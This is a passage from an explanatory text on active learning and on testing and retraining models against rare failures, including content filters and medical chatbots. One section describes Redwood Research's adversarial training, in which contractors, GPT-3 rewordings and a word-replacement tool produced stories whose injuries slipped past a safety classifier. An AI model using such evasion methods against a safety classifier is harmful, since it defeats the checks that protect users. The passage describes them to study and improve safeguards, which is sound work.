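Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates and finds no failures. If the tester drew them at random from the pool, the earlier limit of 3/N puts the prevalence at no more than about 0.3 per cent.

If a surrogate chose the candidates, the limit on the failure rate depends on the minimum chance of selection. Berrada and colleagues set this minimum at a tenth of the chance under random choice, so 1,000 selected tests without a failure guarantee only as much as 100 random ones, and the limit rises to 3 per cent. If the tester has good grounds to believe that every failure was at least 100 times as likely to be selected as under random choice, the limit falls to 0.003 per cent. The same clean result can therefore be much stronger or weaker evidence than random testing would give, depending on how well the surrogate predicts unseen failures. With no minimum and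 no trust in the surrogate, the results give almost no evidence about the candidates that were not selected.

A limit of this kind can be useful when the tester states it precisely. Before analysing GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that any new kind of misbehaviour would occur in less than about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT replies, and their audit of real conversations found none that common. A failure just below that threshold would still occur about 30,000 times in a billion replies. The claim also covers only misbehaviour that the audit could recognise, in the kinds of conversation people were having at the time.

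## Training on the failures that were selected

The eighth condition is that adding each label to the training data improves the model as intended without making it worse elsewhere. In the darkness example, each label removed half of the positions still possible for w and could not make the model worse. Bayes' rule gives an equally definite update for any small model.

A large network changes in a less predictable way. Each training step adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the average loss on a batch of examples. In a batch of 256, one corrected answer has a weight of 1/256 in that average. If the training set has a million examples, about 3,900 steps pass before the program uses that answer again, and some of those steps may undo its effect. The result depends on the step size, the number of passes through the data, how often the developer repeats the example and what the other examples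 contain. Neither BALD nor EPIG accounts for any of this.

### Active selection against random selection

Many studies have compared active and random selection in neural networks, and their results conflict. In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) blame the way the comparisons were run. If a network has poor training settings, active learning can seem to cause an improvement that better settings would also have brought. Lüth and colleagues tuned three settings before selection began. One of their networks then reached about 44 per cent accuracy with 200 training labels, while Bengar and colleagues' networks had needed 1,000. However, the tuning also used a labelled validation set five times the size of the seed set.

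They compared four selection rules with random choice on five image datasets. The gains were generally larger where some classes were much rarer than others, which is encouraging for finding rare failures. The gains were smaller when the network had first learned from unlabelled images. Tamkin and colleagues found the opposite with their mismatched birds and backgrounds, so the effect of pretraining seems to depend on the task. BADGE, which picks a varied set of uncertain examples, never did worse than random choice. BALD and a rule based on plain entropy sometimes did, including on a dataset that the researchers had kept aside until they had fixed every setting.

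A tester can't easily predict which of these results they will get. To compare two rules on a new dataset, the tester has to buy labels for the examples each rule would choose, which can cost more than active learning would save. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. Testers therefore have to rely on other people's experiments on other data.

*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest collection of such experiments. It combined 92 datasets, 28 implementations of selection rules, six batch sizes, three kinds of model and 100 starting points per dataset. The resulting 4.6 million combinations took about 3.6 million hours of processor time. Only the rules based on margin, the difference in probability between the two most probable classes, beat random choice overall. On most datasets, the rules differed by less than 1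 per cent.

Details of the software often mattered more than the idea behind a rule. Scores from two implementations of a rule called QUIRE had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.79 for two implementations of random choice. When Gonsior and colleagues ranked the rules using random subsets of their results, subsets with fewer than about 2,000 combinations often gave quite different rankings from the full set. This may explain why smaller studies contradict one another.

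These results are strong evidence that active learning brings little benefit on ordinary small tasks, but much weaker evidence about dangerous failures in large systems. No dataset had more than 20,000 examples, and the models were small networks, support vector machines and random forests. Runs that crashed or exceeded a time limit counted as zero, which lowered the ranking of slow rules. The main score also weighted each class by its size, so a rule that doubled accuracy on a class making up 1 per cent of the data would hardly have raised its score.

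A second comparison from 2025 shows that the advantage of active learning can depend on how the random sample is drawn. *nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025) studied which blocks of a three-dimensional medical scan to give an expert, who outlines organs, tumours or other structures in them. Across more than 7,500 training runs, every active method beat plain random choice. But most of a scan is background, so a random block often contains nothing to outline. When a fixed share of the random blocks had to contain one of these structures, no active method reliably beat random choice. A tester of a medical chatbot could similarly compare the surrogate's choices with questions drawn at random from those about infants' doses, since a surrogate that can't beat those questions adds nothing to what the tester already knew.

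### Data chosen for one model and used by another

Developers often replace a model but keep its training data. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested what happens when one model selects the data and another learns from it. They used three kinds of text classifier: a support vector machine, a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words, and an LSTM, which reads the words in order. Each model selected the texts it was least certain about. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy after training on a fifth of the pool, averaged over ten runs.

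| Task | Random texts | Chosen by the LSTM | Chosen by the convolutional network | Chosen by the support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.2% | 67.0% | 65.8% | 65.1% |
| Subjective or objective | 86.7% | 87.6% | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| Type of question | 71.5% | 73.3% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| Product reviews | 68.0% | 66.3% | 66.5% | 66.6% |

Across all the text classification results that Lowell and colleagues report, active selection beat random selection in 60.9 per cent of cases when the same model selected the examples and was trained on them, but in only 37.5 per cent when a different model was trained on them. In a second task, finding the names of people and places in text, active selection helped consistently, even when the model changed.

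These models are old, but the question is still open for newer ones. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) traces the concern to a 2009 survey by Settles and points out that researchers rarely test it, although datasets often stay in use longer than the models that selected them. A list of one chatbot's failures may therefore be poor training data for the next. The labels remain correct, since the right dose for a 1.2 kg child stays the same, but the new chatbot may already answer the listed questions correctly and fail on others.

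### How many labels to spend at random

In *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, Cui and Lu (2026) offer one theoretical explanation for the uneven results. They analyse a two-stage plan. The tester first labels a random seed set and trains a linear classifier on it. The tester then uses the rest of the budget to label the candidates closest to that classifier's boundary, and trains a final classifier on all the labels.

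For a fixed labeling budget, the final error is lowest with a seed set of intermediate size. If the set is too small, the first classifier is inaccurate and selects uninformative candidates, while too large a set leaves few labels for selection. Between these extremes, the error also peaks where the number of seed labels is about equal to the number of input dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and a pool of 8,000 candidates, the peak comes at about 1,000 seed labels. The first classifier overfits there, so it selects a biased set of candidates. Moving labels from selection to the seed set can therefore make the final classifier worse.

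Cui and Lu checked the main result on chest X-rays that clinicians had labelled for pneumonia. The error again fell and then rose as the share of labels in the seed set grew. They also found a problem with earlier theory, which assumed that training the first classifier used none of the label budget. Under that assumption, selecting easy candidates far from the boundary can help when the classifier is excellent and labels are few. When the first classifier's labels came out of the same budget, this rule did worse than choosing candidates near the boundary.

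The theory covers average error on two equally common classes, with no wrong labels. When dangerous answers are rare, a random seed set may well contain none. The first classifier then has no boundary to guide selection, so the tester needs one of the other sources of seeds.

### A content filter trained on real traffic

Active learning looks much more useful for catching something rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a filter to detect sexual, hateful, violent and other undesired text. Hateful threats made up about 0.02 per cent of sampled user prompts, so labelling random traffic would have yielded very few.

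Their rule selected some texts at random, to keep part of the data representative, some that the current filter scored above a threshold, and some with scores near 0.5. To test the rule, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the filter scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 that the rule selected. The researchers then repeated the process, selecting the texts at random instead.

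| Kind of text | Share of random selections | Share of active selections |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |

For hateful threats, these shares amount to about 40 examples instead of 2. The filter also improved more with active selection in all eight categories. The size of that improvement is less certain for the rarest categories, because the validation set held about 5,500 texts, and a random sample of that size would contain only one or two hateful threats.

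The rule mostly finds text that the filter already rates as possibly abusive. If the filter rates a new form of abuse as clearly harmless, only the random part can select it, at the same low rate as random testing.

Extra examples could also teach the filter false associations. It classed the harmless phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase were hateful. It also gave high hate scores to a sentence about disliking black cats. To correct this, Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples, many of which applied the same insult to groups of people and to objects. The next table shows the effect on a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the filter catches more undesired text with fewer false alarms.

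| Training data | Hateful content | Hateful threats | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.393 | 0.165 |
| With 69,000 synthetic examples added | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.093 |
| With 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic added as well | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped with hateful content but nearly halved the score for graphic violence. Labelled texts from real traffic then raised all three scores. In a separate test, the researchers added a much larger set of generated texts and labelled each one from the instructions that had produced it, without a human check. This made the filter worse, so testers who use a language model to turn one failure into thousands of training examples have reason to check the labels first.

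### Training against people who look for failures

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, paid people to attack a classifier while improving it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system meant to continue a story without any character getting hurt. A language model writes the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters is meant to reject it if it introduces an injury. A failure is an injury that the classifier lets through.

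The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story snippets. The researchers then added examples in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5 per cent.
2. The language model GPT-3 reworded such snippets, which gave another 12,514 that the classifier accepted.
3. Contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

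Each time the researchers added new examples, they removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so the later classifiers trained on better examples but the same number of them. Many of the supposed failures turned out to be harmless. Labellers found an injury in 46 per cent of the handwritten snippets, 21 per cent of the reworded ones and 62 per cent of those made with the tool.

| Measure | First classifier | Final classifier |
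|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

After the three rounds, failures were about twice as hard to find, but a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 in eight hours. Results on ordinary snippets did not improve, since even the first classifier missed only two injuries there. A developer who had looked only at ordinary data would have concluded that the three rounds had achieved nothing. The low miss rate on ordinary snippets came mostly from a very strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2 per cent, including a quarter of the harmless snippets.

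The remaining failures also seemed milder. The worst one in a sample from the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final classifier implied that a character's father had died earlier. But one researcher made this judgement from only ten snippets per classifier. When the researchers attacked the classifiers, they could still produce failures involving direct injuries that the contractors had not found.

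### Selecting data during large-scale training

The strongest evidence that selection can pay at scale comes from work that saves computation instead of labels. Developers often have billions of pictures with captions from the web and can't afford to train on all of them for long. In *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023) used small models to choose the examples from which a large one would learn next. They scored each example by its learnability:

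learnability(x) = loss of the model in training on x − loss of a reference model on x

The reference model has already finished training. A high score means that the new model gets the example wrong but that a model can learn it. This helps the method avoid the unreadable pictures and wrong captions that tend to be collected by rules that pick examples only for their large loss. On two very large collections, the method needed 46 and 51 per cent fewer training steps than random choice to reach the same performance. With the computation for scoring included, it saved up to 25 per cent of the computation.

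In *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) scored whole batches because their training method contrasts each example with the others in its batch. Using a reference model trained on a small, carefully chosen collection, they trained models that outperformed the best existing ones with up to 13 times fewer steps and 10 times less computation.

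These savings are far larger than the differences Gonsior and colleagues found, but they concern average performance. Rare failures have as little weight in an average loss as they do in EPIG, so two chatbots with the same average loss can differ greatly in how often they recommend an overdose.

A developer could also use learnability to correct dangerous failures, but only those for which the reference model already predicts the right answer. If both models have a loss of 5 bits on a question about a child's dose, its learnability is zero, the same as for an unreadable picture, and the program doesn't select it. If pharmacists had checked the reference model's training data and the reference model's loss on the question were 0.5 bits, the learnability would be 4.5 bits and the program would probably select the question.

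### Repairing one failure or the whole class

After retraining, a developer will usually test the chatbot again on the prompts that are known to have made it fail. If it now answers them correctly, the fault may be fixed, or the chatbot may have memorised the corrected answers. The developer can tell which only by testing it on other prompts that made it fail before retraining and were left out of the training data.

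Suppose a search finds that a medical chatbot misreads decimal points in questions about 50 drugs. The developer retrains it on the failures for 40 of the drugs and sets aside those for the other ten, which makes several further tests possible.

| Questions kept out of training | Likely meaning of a bad result |
|---|---|
| New wordings of the training questions | The chatbot memorised particular sentences |
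| Decimal points with the ten other drugs | The repair covers only the drugs in the training data |
| Safe questions that contain a decimal point | The chatbot now refuses or changes correct answers |
| A different fault, such as a weight in pounds | The repair did not make the chatbot more careful in general |
| Ordinary questions | The training did damage elsewhere |

Redwood's second round produced several rewordings of each handwritten snippet. If a developer split such a collection at random into training and test sets, close copies would land in both, and a classifier that had memorised the originals would pass the test. Splitting by drug or by cause avoids this, but someone first has to work out the cause of each failure.

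Ziegler and colleagues' experiment includes a partial test of this kind. The classifiers from the first two rounds had not trained on any snippets made with the tool, yet contractors using the tool took longer to find failures in each classifier than in the one before it. Training on one kind of attack therefore gave some protection against another. But the two kinds were closely related, since contractors were looking for hidden injuries in short stories both times. The earlier experiment with paid workers was less hopeful, because a model trained on the mistakes the workers had found did poorly on the mistakes from a random sample.

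The old failures are also an unfair test for comparing versions. A classifier's list of failures contains only examples it got wrong, so any later version will look better on them. Ziegler and colleagues allowed for this by also testing the earlier classifiers on failures found in the final one. These worked nearly as well against the earlier versions, which suggests that most of the remaining faults had been there from the start.

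A developer who knows of several types of failure can test whether training on some types also fixes others by leaving out one type at a time. With five types, this takes five rounds of training, perhaps on a smaller copy of the system. Suppose the failure rate on the four types in the training data falls from 50 per cent to zero each time, while the rate on the fifth falls only to 45 per cent. The training then does little for types it leaves out, so the developer should expect most undiscovered types to remain. Even a large fall on the fifth type would be weaker evidence than it appears if the same search had found all five, because the undiscovered types are the ones that this search missed. A type found another way, such as through a hospital's incident reports, is a better test.
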